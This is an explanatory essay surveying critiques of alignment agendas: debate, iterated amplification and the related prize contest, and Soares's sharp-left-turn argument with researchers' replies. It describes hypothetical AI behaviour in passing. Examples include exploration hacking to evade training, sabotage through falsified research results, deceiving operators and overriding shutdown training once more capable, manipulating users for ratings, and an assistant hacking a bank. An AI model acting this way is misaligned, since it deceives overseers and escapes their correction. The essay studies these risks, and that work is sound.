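# Critical reviews of whole alignment research agendas

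## What an alignment research agenda is and how a whole one can be reviewed

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers train a modern AI system by repeatedly rewarding or correcting its outputs, rather than programming its behaviour line by line. The system's behaviour shifts towards whatever earned the reward. This works when somebody can tell good outputs from bad ones. For tasks that nobody can judge well, developers use a measurable stand-in, and the system learns to score well on the stand-in. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of an AI system that maximises users' reported satisfaction and may end up manipulating people into giving high ratings. Researchers call this kind of failure reward misspecification. Another kind, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even when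 the reward is right. The system does what its developers want in training, then pursues something else in situations that training did not cover.

A research agenda is a programme of connected research that rests on shared assumptions about how people could achieve alignment. The boundaries are loose. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) is an annual catalogue of the field, and its companion page, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology* (2025), puts the number of agendas at about 70. The compilers treat an agenda as an abstraction over many papers and organisations, which may be connected by similar methods, similar aims, or ties between a leader and some collaborators. Their examples range from the Circuits work at the AI company Anthropic, which is very coherent, to "iterative alignment", the routine work of nudging models towards better outputs,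 which is enormous and has no leader.

Critics of a whole agenda ask whether the programme could reach its goal at all and whether people should keep working on it, while most scientific criticism addresses single papers. The catalogue describes technical critiques of agendas as "somewhat rare", though its compilers thought their search had missed many.

### The parts of an agenda that a critic can attack

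An agenda has five parts that a critic can dispute: the problem it targets, the mechanism it proposes, its assumptions about future AI systems, its theory of change (the steps by which its results should make AI safer), and its claim to be better than the alternatives. An objection can refute one part without affecting the others, so it helps to know which part a critic is disputing. Debate is a good example because its inventors wrote down most of the five.

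*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for two AI systems and a human judge. Both systems receive a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge then picks the system that gave the most true and useful information, and the other system loses. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One system, Alice, proposes Alaska, and the other, Bob, proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one side has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only the line of argument that the two systems chose to dispute, which leaves out most of the considerations that bear on Alaska and Bali.

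Debate targets scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot check unaided, which is narrower than alignment. Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with human players, told AXRP podcast host Daniel Filan that debate will not save a robot that walks off a cliff because it does not know what a cliff is. A critic may still object that scalable oversight is the wrong problem for people to work on, and can use catalogues to count how many agendas address each problem. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Orthodox Problems* (2025) matches agendas to a list of core problems by the researcher davidad. It lists 24 agendas under the difficulty of specifying human values and only 6 under corrigibility, which is an AI system's disposition to help its overseers correct it or shut it down.

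Debate rests on Irving and colleagues' claim that, in the game, it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, honesty is the best strategy, and training copies of a system against each other should push both towards it. The judge needs to hear only one line of argument, because an able opponent would have steered it towards any weak point. Irving and colleagues added a theorem by analogy with complexity theory. With perfect play, a judge capable only of quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE. Without an opponent, the same judge checking one system's answer can settle only problems in the class NP, which computer scientists believe to be much smaller. Irving and colleagues also listed objections to debate, the first being that people may side with whatever they already believed, however good the reply.

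The assumptions about future AI systems are easier to miss. The two debaters must be about equally strong, or the stronger could tell lies that the weaker cannot refute. Training must also produce debaters that argue well. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worry about exploration hacking, in which a system avoids trying certain winning moves so that training never reinforces them. They do not yet know how to rule this out, which they call a major gap. They also assume that the system is not *extremely* superhuman, and that debaters cannot win with obfuscated arguments, which are long false arguments whose flaw neither side can locate.

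Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, also give the fullest theory of change for debate. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. Four claims have to hold:

1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that plays the game well gives mostly correct answers.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment, because training continues.
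4. The setting is one in which a small rate of errors cannot cause a disaster.

The fourth claim limits the whole argument to low-stakes uses. A critic could accept every theorem and experiment about debate and still reject the agenda by arguing that companies will use such systems where the stakes are high. Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case along these lines, and their sketch is meant to show which pieces are missing.

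The last part is the comparison with other approaches. Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would produce systems about as strong as those trained without safety measures, since developers are less likely to adopt a safe method that makes their systems less capable. They also saw an advantage over iterated amplification, the rival scheme from which debate grew, because debate could work even when no human could think of the right sub-questions. In the same passage, they conceded that this advantage disappears if an adversarial questioner is added to amplification. A critic cannot assess these comparisons by reading about debate alone.

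### Four other agendas

In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question with help from several copies of an AI model. She breaks the question into smaller ones, gives these to the copies, and combines their answers. For a question about a holiday, one copy might look up the price of flights, another the climate, and another the travel restrictions. Developers then train the model to imitate the whole team, and copies of the improved model help in the next round. With H for the person and A[n] for the model after n rounds, the rule is A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where distilling means training one fast model to reproduce the team's answers. Christiano and colleagues wrote that, if all goes well, the final model approximates the behaviour of an exponentially large team of copies of the person. The scheme depends on factored cognition, the idea that separate workers can solve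 a hard question by answering small pieces of it without seeing the whole.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. They break the network into interacting components, describe what each computes, and intervene on the components to check the description. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder, which represents a network's internal activity as a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature will match a concept people recognise. An overseer who could read a network this way would not have to take its answers on trust. The agenda has already split. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has a separate entry for "pragmatic interpretability", whose adherents have given up on complete reverse-engineering and apply lighter tools to particular safety problems.

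According to shard theory, reinforcement learning, or training by reward, gives a system many values, or "shards", each active in certain contexts, rather than one overarching goal. A household robot might come to value a tidy kitchen when it is in the kitchen and a cheerful owner when the owner is in the room, without maximising either. If training works this way, developers might not need to write down a perfect objective, but they would need to learn which rewards, given when, produce which values.

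Agent foundations is the most theoretical of the group. Its researchers look for mathematical accounts of agency, decision-making and optimisation. In Arb Research's summary of the theory of change, they would first work out rigorously what agents are and what it would mean for them to be aligned. They would then derive impossibility results and necessary conditions, and eventually use these to design systems that stay safe while they reflect on themselves. Little of this work involves present-day models, so a critic has few experiments to dispute and is more likely to ask whether this plan will take too long for the time available.

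Agendas emphasize different parts, so an objection that would be fatal to one may hardly matter to another. Shard theory is mostly a claim about how AI systems turn out and includes little mechanism, while amplification is nearly all mechanism.

### How reviewing an agenda differs from reviewing a paper

Reviewers of an agenda, unlike referees of a paper, have no finished text to work from. Iterated amplification, for example, is as much a family of proposals as a single one. Many of the eleven entries in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) build on it in different ways. The 2018 critique *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* relied mainly on one post that explained the scheme. A commenter replied that the post left out corrigibility, which the commenter considered central to how the scheme should achieve alignment, and the critic had to address corrigibility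 in a separate piece. The debate agenda has also changed. The 2025 safety case sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, in which one system breaks its case into subclaims and the other assigns a probability to each. The protocol's inventors had not yet published it when the sketch appeared. Such revisions may be ordinary progress, or they may be what the philosopher Imre Lakatos described, in which a research programme gives up its outer claims to protect its core.

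Most of the results that would show whether an agenda works also don't exist yet. In the original debate experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to an image classifier that could see nothing else. With six pixels revealed, the classifier was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9% accurate when the programs debated. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five algorithmic puzzles, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the human. They acknowledged that this did not show whether people can break interesting real-world tasks into smaller ones. A referee could accept both papers without reservation and still have almost no idea whether either agenda will work.

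A reviewer of an agenda has to judge where effort should go next, whereas a reviewer of a paper has to judge whether its claims are sound. A known flaw in an agenda does not settle that question. Buhl and colleagues suggest that several independent safety arguments might add up to a decent case even if each has holes, so an agenda with a hole in it could still deserve its researchers. Much also depends on how many researchers there are and what they would otherwise be doing. Arb Research estimates that iterative alignment has more than 500 full-time workers in some sense, while natural abstractions (a theory of the concepts that different minds might share) has between 1 and 10. It estimates that the learning-theoretic agenda, a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, has 3 workers, so a critique that persuades one of them to leave can remove a third of the programme.

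### Kinds of criticism

Critics have gone about the task in six main ways, and each can establish something different.

- Argument. The critic reasons from the agenda's premises to a way in which it would fail. This can show that a step does not follow, or that the plan needs the solution to some other hard problem first. A recent case is *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which makes the complaint that research on alignment safety cases took the term from safety-critical industries and neglected their practice of using a safety case throughout a system's life.
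- Restatement. The critic rewrites a loosely worded theory as separate claims, each of which could be true or false. Doing so can reveal which claims carry the weight and whether they fit together, before anybody tests them.
- Experiment. Here the critic tries the mechanism on people or on existing models, and can show that it works or fails under those conditions. How far the result carries over to more capable systems stays open. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the best way of pooling several human judges raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, while weaker AI judges gained nothing comparable in most settings and sometimes got worse. That bears directly on any plan to save human time by letting models do the judging.
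- Proof. A theorem can fix what a mechanism could or could not do under stated assumptions, with certainty. It cannot show that real systems meet the assumptions, and Irving and colleagues called their own complexity results "analogies only".
- Expert review. Somebody who knows the field examines an agenda's record and prospects, perhaps for a funder. Sometimes the agenda's owners ask for the attack themselves, which people in the field call red-teaming. Such a review can establish whether informed people expect the work to repay its cost, and it is only as good as their judgement.
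- Survey. The compilers cover many agendas briefly. A survey can show where effort goes and which objections are in circulation, though hardly whether the objections are right. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry, and its entry for debate lists a single critique, from 2022.

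## Arguments against iterated amplification

Paul Christiano, who devised iterated amplification, answered its critics at length in public and at one point paid people to criticize it. Most critics object to the rule A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), in which a person H, helped by copies of the current model A[n], produces the answers that train the next model, A[n+1].

The argument that iterated amplification is safe works by induction. The first model, A[0], has to be weak and free of any tendency to work against people. In each round, Amplify has to produce a team more capable than the current model, A[n], and still free of that tendency. Distil then has to compress the team into one fast model without bringing the tendency back. If every round meets these conditions, the last model is capable and safe. If one round fails, the person in the next round gets help from a corrupted model,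 and later rounds are not guaranteed to repair the damage.

Stuart Armstrong, in *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, doubted that a round of amplification and distillation could "preserve" alignment in any useful sense, because a system is aligned only for certain tasks and at certain levels of power. A spam filter, for example, is harmless as long as it cannot affect which messages people send and receive. Armstrong agreed that developers could probably ensure that each new system is safe when it performs the previous system's tasks using only the options that system had. But they need the new system to be safe when it performs more tasks and has more options.

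Wei Dai, a frequent critic of alignment proposals, replied that Christiano hopes to pass on corrigibility, which is not tied to particular tasks. A system with slightly wrong values has a reason to resist correction. Dai thought it would probably take a larger error in learning corrigibility to make a system resist, but added that this difference might not be real. Armstrong's objection therefore defeats any version of iterated amplification that infers safety on new tasks from safety on old ones. But it shows only that the corrigibility version is missing a premise, namely that a disposition learned on easy tasks will persist on hard ones.

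### Whether aligned parts make an aligned whole

The best-known critique is *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Yudkowsky warned that he might have misunderstood the scheme. He published the critique with Christiano's replies between his paragraphs, and Christiano began by agreeing that all the difficulties were legitimate.

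Yudkowsky's first objection is that a system made of aligned parts need not be aligned. He borrowed an example from the philosopher John Searle, in which a man who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for handling Chinese symbols. The room as a whole might hold a conversation in Chinese that the man cannot follow. Yudkowsky pointed out that the man could not use the room to order the dish he wanted. Similarly, kind and honest people could operate the pieces of a huge computation without their kindness affecting what it did, because none of them could tell what it was doing.

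Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task that amplification could not manage, and Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that uses second derivatives without computing all of them. He imagined workers who each live for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. He chose this task because it has no everyday metaphor that one worker could pass to the next. He argued that if the workers cannot invent the method, amplification is too weak. If they invent it by mechanically following a program that none of them understands, then the reasoning happens in the program, and the workers' good intentions don't affect it.

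Christiano replied that he had never argued from the goodness of the parts. In his view, systems become misaligned because some specific process of optimisation pushes them that way. He wants to start with agents that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He conceded that aligned agents can still end up carrying out an unaligned optimisation, and that amplification works only if people can add capability without doing so. One commenter thought it absurd to claim that no pressure towards misalignment existed, since even human employees have interests of their own. Christiano answered that removing the pressure was a goal, not something he claimed to have achieved, and listed three ways it could creep back:

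- people might deliberately use powerful optimisation to stay competitive;
- ideas might spread through the team because they are good at spreading;
- a harmful plan might arise in one of the workers.

Christiano also proposed an experiment in which he and Yudkowsky would look for simple, concrete tasks on which their intuitions differed and see whether people could split them up. The tasks would have to be easier than inventing an algorithm, which was far beyond the machine learning of 2018. He guessed in the comments that good demonstrations would arrive within one to two years. Two years later a reader asked whether they had, and he answered "I think not". He considered progress on easier questions reasonable but much slower than he had hoped.

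How much time each worker has matters a great deal. One sceptical commenter accepted that 100,000 scientists, working for a week each in succession, could plausibly match one scientist working for a year, but doubted that ten million scientists with ten minutes each could match one scientist with a week. A scientist with a week can spend a day or two absorbing what others have found and still have time to add something, while one with ten minutes only has time to follow instructions.

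Yudkowsky raised a related doubt about how far amplification can go. Christiano had compared it to AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by searching ahead from a position and then training a network to reproduce the search's results. But AlphaGo had an outside check, because the rules of Go determine who won. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine a network whose moves improve somewhat the longer it runs, and a second network trained to immediately produce the moves the first would end up with. Without an outside score, he argued, this process can only converge on the answers the original network would eventually have reached. Christiano agreed that amplification can do no better than letting a person think for as long as they like, but he didn't consider this a serious limit because he expects people to reach good enough answers eventually.

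Yudkowsky refuted the inference that a system made of aligned parts must itself be aligned, but Christiano had not defended that inference. Yudkowsky did not show that the workers can succeed only by running a program they don't understand. That would follow if some necessary tasks could not be split into pieces that a person understands, but neither man had evidence beyond intuition about whether such tasks exist.

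### How exact the imitation must be

Yudkowsky thought the best idea in amplification was training by imitation. An exact imitation of a decent person would be as decent as the original, whereas a system rewarded for winning people's approval may manipulate them.

He explained the advantage of exact imitation with what he called the "X-and-only-X" problem. Suppose developers want a program that solves a Rubik's Cube and does nothing else. Training it to do X, solving the cube, is easy because they can run the program and count its moves. But it might also do something hidden, such as varying the electrical activity in the computer's memory to transmit mobile phone signals, and no simple test rules out every hidden behavior. Exact imitation avoids the problem because the copy has only the properties of the person it imitates.

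Any real imitation will be inexact, however, and the result depends on the kind of error. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy known to be the same person with an IQ five points lower. But if developers know only that people can't tell the copy from the original, they have no protection against differences people can't detect. He also argued that imitating someone closely is harder than outperforming them. For example, it is easier to build a program that beats the nineteenth-century Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar would mistake for his. A system able to imitate a person perfectly would therefore already have to be smarter than people, and developers would need to trust it before they could start using their method for producing trustworthy systems.

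Christiano agreed with nearly all of this and said he had not been relying on perfect imitation. He planned to deal with hidden side effects in two other ways. One is informed oversight, in which a smarter overseer (the amplified team from the same round) can see enough of the weaker system's reasoning to notice when an action serves some unwanted purpose. The other is reliability, a set of techniques for finding situations where a system would behave badly, or for proving that there are none. Christiano called both problems hard and said if either proved impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed.

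This argument refutes a version of amplification that relies on imitation alone. The version Christiano defended still stands, but it now depends on solving two other unsolved problems, as well as on people being able to split up hard questions. Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange in his *Alignment Newsletter*, was most worried about splitting up questions and about imitation. He was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if overseers had strong tools for interpreting models, but much less optimistic if they also needed formal verification.

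### Whether the settings fit together

Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that Christiano's replies, taken one at a time, seemed to solve one difficulty by making another worse. He could see no single, consistent choice of settings that made the whole scheme work. The conflicts he described come to something like this:

| Setting | Problem if high | Problem if low |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that each imitated person works | Developers cannot collect enough training examples | Nobody understands more than a fragment |
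| Exactness of imitation | The imitator must already be superintelligent | Harmful side effects can hide in the errors |
| Number of rival models used to expose dishonest ones | Computing costs become ruinous | There may be no honest model among them |

The last row refers to an idea that Christiano had mentioned in conversation. Developers would train a million varied predictors of human behaviour, hoping that at least one was honest. Wherever the predictors disagreed, a real person would supply the true answer, and the developers would discard the predictors that had been wrong. Yudkowsky calculated that this could take 14 million samples, each requiring a person to think for a day. Christiano believed that a few samples per bad predictor would be enough, but he had meanwhile given up on large ensembles for other reasons and called them doomed. Yudkowsky would have tolerated a system that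 ran about twenty times slower than its unsafe rivals, while Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal.

The ensemble is the only component both men agreed to abandon. The broader complaint is harder to assess. Christiano answered each point separately and never set out a complete combination of settings, which is the pattern Yudkowsky had complained about. But Yudkowsky had shown only that he couldn't find such a combination, not that none exists. Christiano's main defence was that every approach to alignment needs a better understanding of dangerous optimisation and ways of ruling out hidden side effects, and that work on agent foundations would mostly postpone them. That is a reason to keep working on amplification, but it doesn't make amplification more likely to succeed.

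Yudkowsky concluded that iterated amplification could not produce a powerful aligned system unless its builders already had an aligned superintelligence. He still recommended giving Christiano as much money as Christiano could use, because he thought ideas that squarely addressed even one difficulty were rare.

### The prize for showing that amplification was doomed

Christiano's *Prize for probable problems* (March 2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach would fail. Entrants had until 20 April to post a link in the comments, and they could submit work they had already published. Christiano would choose one to three winners however he liked, without promising that his choices would be defensible. He admitted that the contest was unfair because he had not explained his ideas clearly enough to make them easy to refute.

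Christiano already knew of many possible problems, so he asked entrants to describe a problem, work through the plausible responses, and show that the natural fixes fail systematically. A good entry would support a conclusion about all possible solutions, though only informally. Christiano compared this to cryptography, where people trust a cipher without having ruled out every conceivable attack. He accepted strange scenarios and hostile opponents because he wanted a method that would work under very pessimistic assumptions. His own list of potentially fatal obstacles included the possibility that some parts of human thinking are too big to learn safely as a whole but can't be split up safely either.

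Wei Dai's *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), together with the discussion around it, won $5,000. Dai started from a safety measure in Christiano's plan, which gives each overseer only small questions because a long or cleverly written input might manipulate them. Christiano had accepted that some abilities would be lost this way. For example, a translator who sees one word at a time can't use most of the knowledge they draw on when reading whole sentences in context.

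Dai argued that corrigibility is like translation. To help someone without taking control away from them, a person considers the whole request, forms a picture of who is asking, and weighs what they said against what they would want. People cannot explain how they do this, so they cannot break it into small steps. A system trained on small pieces would interpret requests too literally and fail to detect its mistakes.

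Dai then considered the natural fix of letting the system learn these skills later from books, recordings and conversations with people. He argued that if the system learns from outside sources, the amplified team contributes very little, and developers might as well use ordinary machine learning. He also argued that the original dilemma returns with the outside teachers. If the system learns from a person in large pieces, it may corrupt that person and then learn the corrupted version, and if it learns in small pieces, it misses what it needs. This is very close to the form of argument Christiano had requested.

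Dai described an assistant that, when its user asks for money, hacks into a bank because it doesn't realise that the user would object. Christiano replied that this was a mistake, not incorrigible behaviour, and that the assistant would be incorrigible if it hid the hack to avoid being corrected. He hoped to find a small core of reasoning that would never lead an assistant to resist correction in this way, and to let amplification gradually add the understanding that prevents mistakes like the hack. He called Dai's argument a "reasonable but not decisive objection". Dai accepted that he had misread the term "corrigibility" and said so at the top of his post, but he pointed out that an assistant much worse than a person at understanding its user would have to refuse most requests or make more mistakes than a person would. Dai's argument defeats the hope that a system trained on small pieces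 would start out with a human grasp of what its user wants. It remains unclear whether the system could acquire that grasp safely, and Christiano's answer relied on a core of reasoning that he had not yet found.

Eric Langlois won $3,000 for a comment on security amplification, the attempt to build a team that is harder to trick than any of its members. Christiano's method for this was meta-execution, in which each worker sees only a short message and refers to everything else by pointers that other workers can follow. Langlois observed that such a framework is Turing-complete, meaning it can carry out any computation if given the right instructions. Not every team built within it has this power, but engineers keep finding simple systems that have it by accident. For example, the single processor instruction that copies data from one place to another is enough to carry out any computation.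 In return-oriented programming, attackers make a program do what they want by chaining together fragments of its existing code.

An attacker might do the same to a team of workers, using an input that fools no single worker but makes the team as a whole run the attacker's program. William Saunders added that if developers accept this risk and hope such inputs are rare, restricting what each worker sees could backfire, because no worker would see enough to recognise an attack. Langlois and Saunders weakened the argument that secure workers make a secure team, but they did not show that attackers could find the necessary inputs. Christiano described Langlois's comment as an intuition pump for why the problem is harder than it looks.

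The remaining $2,000 went to Saunders for a post that explained the design constraint behind both of these arguments. Christiano classed it as a clarification, not a new discovery. Saunders distinguished high-bandwidth oversight, in which the overseer reads large inputs, from low-bandwidth oversight, in which the overseer sees only small ones. Many readers had pictured the high-bandwidth version, with a thoughtful person using all their judgement. In the low-bandwidth version, early models cannot learn anybody's values and have to rely on corrigibility instead. In the comments on Dai's post, Saunders said that overseers who see a lot may produce a competent system with bad intentions, while those who see little may produce a well-meaning but incompetent one. He did not know whether some intermediate input size would make the system both competent and well-meaning enough.

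### Whether the scheme is redundant

Several critics also suspected that anybody able to make amplification safe would no longer need it. Armstrong argued that solving the hard problems of identifying human preferences would let people program a safe system directly, though he considered this the weakest of his points. Langlois argued that if distillation can carry a person's values from one model to the next, a similar procedure could probably copy them from the person in a single step. Dai asked why developers should not write the overseers' rules as a program if the overseers only follow precise rules on tiny inputs.

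Christiano replied to Dai that such a program might take exponentially long to run, and that amplification could turn it into something fast enough to compete with ordinary AI. He added that even a person limited to small inputs can express far more than hand-written code can. The reply to Langlois was that distillation starts from a powerful system that is already aligned and only has to make a faster one. If developers could do the same without the powerful system, they should skip amplification. These replies seem adequate to me on the points they address, because supervising a model is easier when the supervisor is smarter than the model.

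 They fail if amplification cannot produce that smarter supervisor in the first place.

### Whether people can split problems up

In 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth used everyday working life to argue against amplification, presenting his case as a set of deliberately uncharitable intuitions. In the limit, amplification imitates a person who can delegate to an endless tree of assistants, each with a little time and assistants of their own. Wentworth called this an infinite bureaucracy. He argued that real bureaucracies perform badly, even though most of the people in them are trying to help, because coordination is scarce and it is hard to divide a task into parts that fit back together.

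Wentworth gave the example of a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law. Together they usually write a worse contract than an owner who is also an expert in the law. People have had centuries, and strong financial reasons, to solve this problem. He also cited an experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which people passing a problem along in short shifts made little cumulative progress.

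His other argument was about selection. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores the question and sends up a message saying that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. If the message is persuasive, others pass it on whether or not it is true. In an exponentially large tree there are many such messages, and the ones that reach the top are those that workers are most inclined to pass on. This can happen without anyone having bad intentions, and it is one of the pressures Christiano had listed in 2018.

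Dai replied that economists trace most of the inefficiency in organisations to people having different interests, which copies of one person would not have. Wentworth answered that sharing information takes effort even among people who want the same thing. He had seen coordination problems in start-ups of about twenty people where hardly anybody was competing for credit. Another commenter supported him with the example of a shared house during the pandemic. The residents trusted each other but still spent hours each week negotiating rules, until they agreed that everyone could do as they liked if they paid the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection.

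Shah offered two further differences between an AI team and a company. The AI team reuses one model, so developers could work out an elaborate procedure once and have every member follow it, whereas a company has to train each employee. The team could also be enormous, because if each agent can ask two sub-questions, a hundred rounds approximate an organisation of 2^100 members. Wentworth accepted the point about procedures, and said that if the scheme depended on it, researchers should make it central to their proposals and test it on people now. He rejected the point about size because bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow.

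Wentworth's examples are good evidence against the assumption that people can split up most problems with the methods they already use. They are weaker evidence about copies of one model following a procedure refined over many trials, because no organisation has ever worked that way. Even so, a single necessary task that cannot be split up could be enough to make amplification fail. Wentworth thought that many copies of himself would refuse to form a bureaucracy and would instead set up small teams that talked constantly. Such teams might do good work, but their members would read and discuss large amounts of material, which would expose them to the manipulation that Christiano's small questions were meant to prevent.

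## Critiques that go through many agendas one by one

The critics of iterated amplification looked for any way that a single scheme might fail. Other critics name one obstacle that they consider central to alignment, then ask whether each agenda would help overcome it. This lets one critic cover a whole field in a single essay, but all the verdicts then depend on that obstacle being central.

Nate Soares of MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, published a critique of this kind in two parts in 2022. In *A central AI alignment problem*, he described an obstacle he calls the sharp left turn. In a follow-up, he went through about a dozen plans and concluded that hardly anybody was working on this obstacle.

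### The sharp left turn

Soares holds that an AI system's capabilities will generalise further than its alignment does. His argument has four steps:

1. At some point an AI system will become able to master subjects far outside its training, such as bioengineering and psychology, well enough to threaten the whole world.
2. Many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons. A system that developers push far enough will slide into general competence as if into a well.
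3. General competence leaves open what the system is trying to achieve. Nothing pulls its aims towards the developers' aims with comparable strength.
4. A system with almost any aim has a reason to stay in operation. Once it is competent enough to act on that reason, it will override trained habits such as accepting shutdown.

If all four hold, a system's good behaviour before the change is poor evidence of how it will behave afterwards. A workable plan must keep the system aligned through the change or align it afterwards.

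The main evidence is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that passed on more of their genes. Those apes could not reason about genes, but they evolved hunger and sexual desire, which helped them pass their genes on. Humans can reason about genes, but they still eat for pleasure, and they invented contraception. Humans also pulled ahead of other animals abruptly. Their machines fly faster and higher than any bird and carry more cargo, though evolution never selected for engineering. Soares does not assume that the AI system will rewrite its own code, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

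He illustrates the argument with an imaginary company, OpenMind, which trains a system in many games and simulations. The system pursues objectives given in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, and answers moral dilemmas correctly. The company concludes that alignment was easy. Then the system suddenly becomes much more capable. Its training against wishful thinking still works, because accurate beliefs are useful for any aim, but its training to accept shutdown stops working, and it begins to deceive its operators when doing so is useful.

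Soares argues for the last three steps but offers very little support for the sudden jump in ability. He writes that he is "flatly summarizing my point instead of arguing for it". He knows the usual objections but declines to pursue them. One is that natural selection was an unintelligent designer. Another is that humans got ahead by inventing culture, and that AI systems could not gain the same advantage over people, who already have it.

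### The verdicts and the replies

In the follow-up, Soares asked whether each plan would deal with the sharp left turn *if it achieved its own goals*. He kept this apart from whether it was likely to achieve them, so a plan he expected to fail could still get a good mark. His tally came out roughly as follows:

| Soares's judgement | Approaches |
|---|---|
| Attacks part of the problem | About three lines of research supported by MIRI |
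| Could help if it succeeds far beyond his expectations | Natural abstractions, and perhaps very ambitious interpretability |
| Might add a little safety if other research solves the problem | Concept extrapolation and current interpretability |
| Assumes the problem away or tries to avoid it | Truthful AI, eliciting latent knowledge, AI services and at least six others |

The tally is loose. The bottom row includes "superbabies" and political cooperation between AI developers, neither of which is an alignment research agenda, as well as ideas that Soares knew only from conversation. The top row is not independent of his employer, MIRI. He disclosed that MIRI funded, or had offered to fund, nearly everybody whose work he rated this way. He also expected that research to need about a century at its current pace.

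Most of the follow-up consists of imaginary conversations between Soares and other researchers, with Soares writing both sides. He warned that he was probably misrepresenting people and had checked only a few of the dialogues with them. Many of the researchers he discussed replied in the comments, and their replies are at least as informative as his verdicts.

#### Truthful AI

If developers could train AI systems to be truthful, they could ask a system whether it was plotting against them. Soares compared training for truthfulness with an easier task, building a system that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. Diamond is a simple arrangement of carbon atoms, yet nobody knows how to keep a highly capable system aimed at producing it. Truth is a much harder target because its definition depends on what the operators believe and on which omissions count as manipulation. Soares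 concluded that the plan assumes developers can keep a highly capable system aimed at a chosen target, which alignment researchers don't know how to do.

The person who mainly wrote the alignment appendix to the Truthful AI paper replied that the paper claimed that making AI truthful and making it aligned involve many of the same difficulties, so work on one could help the other, and that it had never offered a way around the hard parts. A co-author, answering Soares on another forum, hoped that standards of truthfulness would better prepare society and attract researchers who would not otherwise work on alignment.

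The co-author strongly agreed that the field would be healthier if more people aimed at the central problems, but did not think everybody should do so directly. They could not yet see the hard part clearly and feared that a premature attempt would miss the point, so they preferred to learn about the surrounding questions and return to the central one from time to time. Soares was therefore right that Truthful AI does not solve his problem, and its authors never disputed this, but that does not mean they had overlooked the problem.

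#### Eliciting latent knowledge

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when people cannot check the report. In the plan Soares considered, developers train a second system, called a reporter, alongside the main one. The reporter reveals when the main system starts to contemplate deception, and developers then train it to remove that tendency.

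Soares saw two difficulties. First, gradient descent, which trains a network by repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers to reduce its errors, may offer no quick way to correct a system after a sharp left turn. Much of the system's new ability might then come from elsewhere, as most human technology comes from culture and not from genes. Second, the system's concepts might change faster than the reporter can follow. He imagined a scientist who learns to decode brain scans of mammals throughout their evolution, then finds the tools useless once one species starts thinking about topology. If the reporter does keep up, it must have become highly capable itself, and developers face the Truthful AI problem again because they need some way to keep the reporter honest.

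Christiano, whose Alignment Research Center (ARC) works on ELK, answered at length. He listed four ways in which a system might gain abilities other than by gradient descent:

- it might search internally for good plans or hypotheses;
- patterns of thought might compete inside it, with the most influential taking over;
- it might deliberately improve its own way of thinking;
- it might deploy new algorithms that bring new alignment problems.

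He thought several of these were real problems, but that none was fatal. Aligning an internal search seemed to him much like aligning gradient descent. In his view, a system that was still aligned when it began to improve its own thinking would try to stay aligned, and would treat the dangers of new methods as a problem to solve, as future humans would. He was less sure about competition between patterns of thought, and the one solution he could describe in any detail seemed "tough" but not impossible.

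Christiano's main complaint was that Soares had not described anything definite enough to work on. ARC's researchers write down a particular way a model might reason, then look for a case where their method would fail to reveal what the model knows. Christiano wanted Soares to do the same by describing a computation on which the reporter would fail. He added that existing alignment proposals fail for more basic reasons, which people can state concretely. Nobody had a proposal that overcame those problems and then failed because of a sharp left turn, so this was not a pattern anybody had found in actual failures.

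Wentworth objected that stating a problem precisely may be the hardest part of solving it, so researchers who work only on difficulties they can already describe might never reach the important one. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he did not mean formal. In his analogy, a cryptographer proposes a fix for one known attack, and a sceptic objects that the real difficulty is that security is hard. Security is hard, but only the cryptographer's proposal gives people something to work on. Wentworth said he basically accepted this.

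Christiano's answer shows that Soares's verdict was incomplete, because Soares had identified places where a reporter might fail but gave no reason to think that no reporter could succeed there. The answer does not show that ELK would still work after a sharp left turn, because Christiano had no finished method to test and had considered only the mechanisms he could think of.

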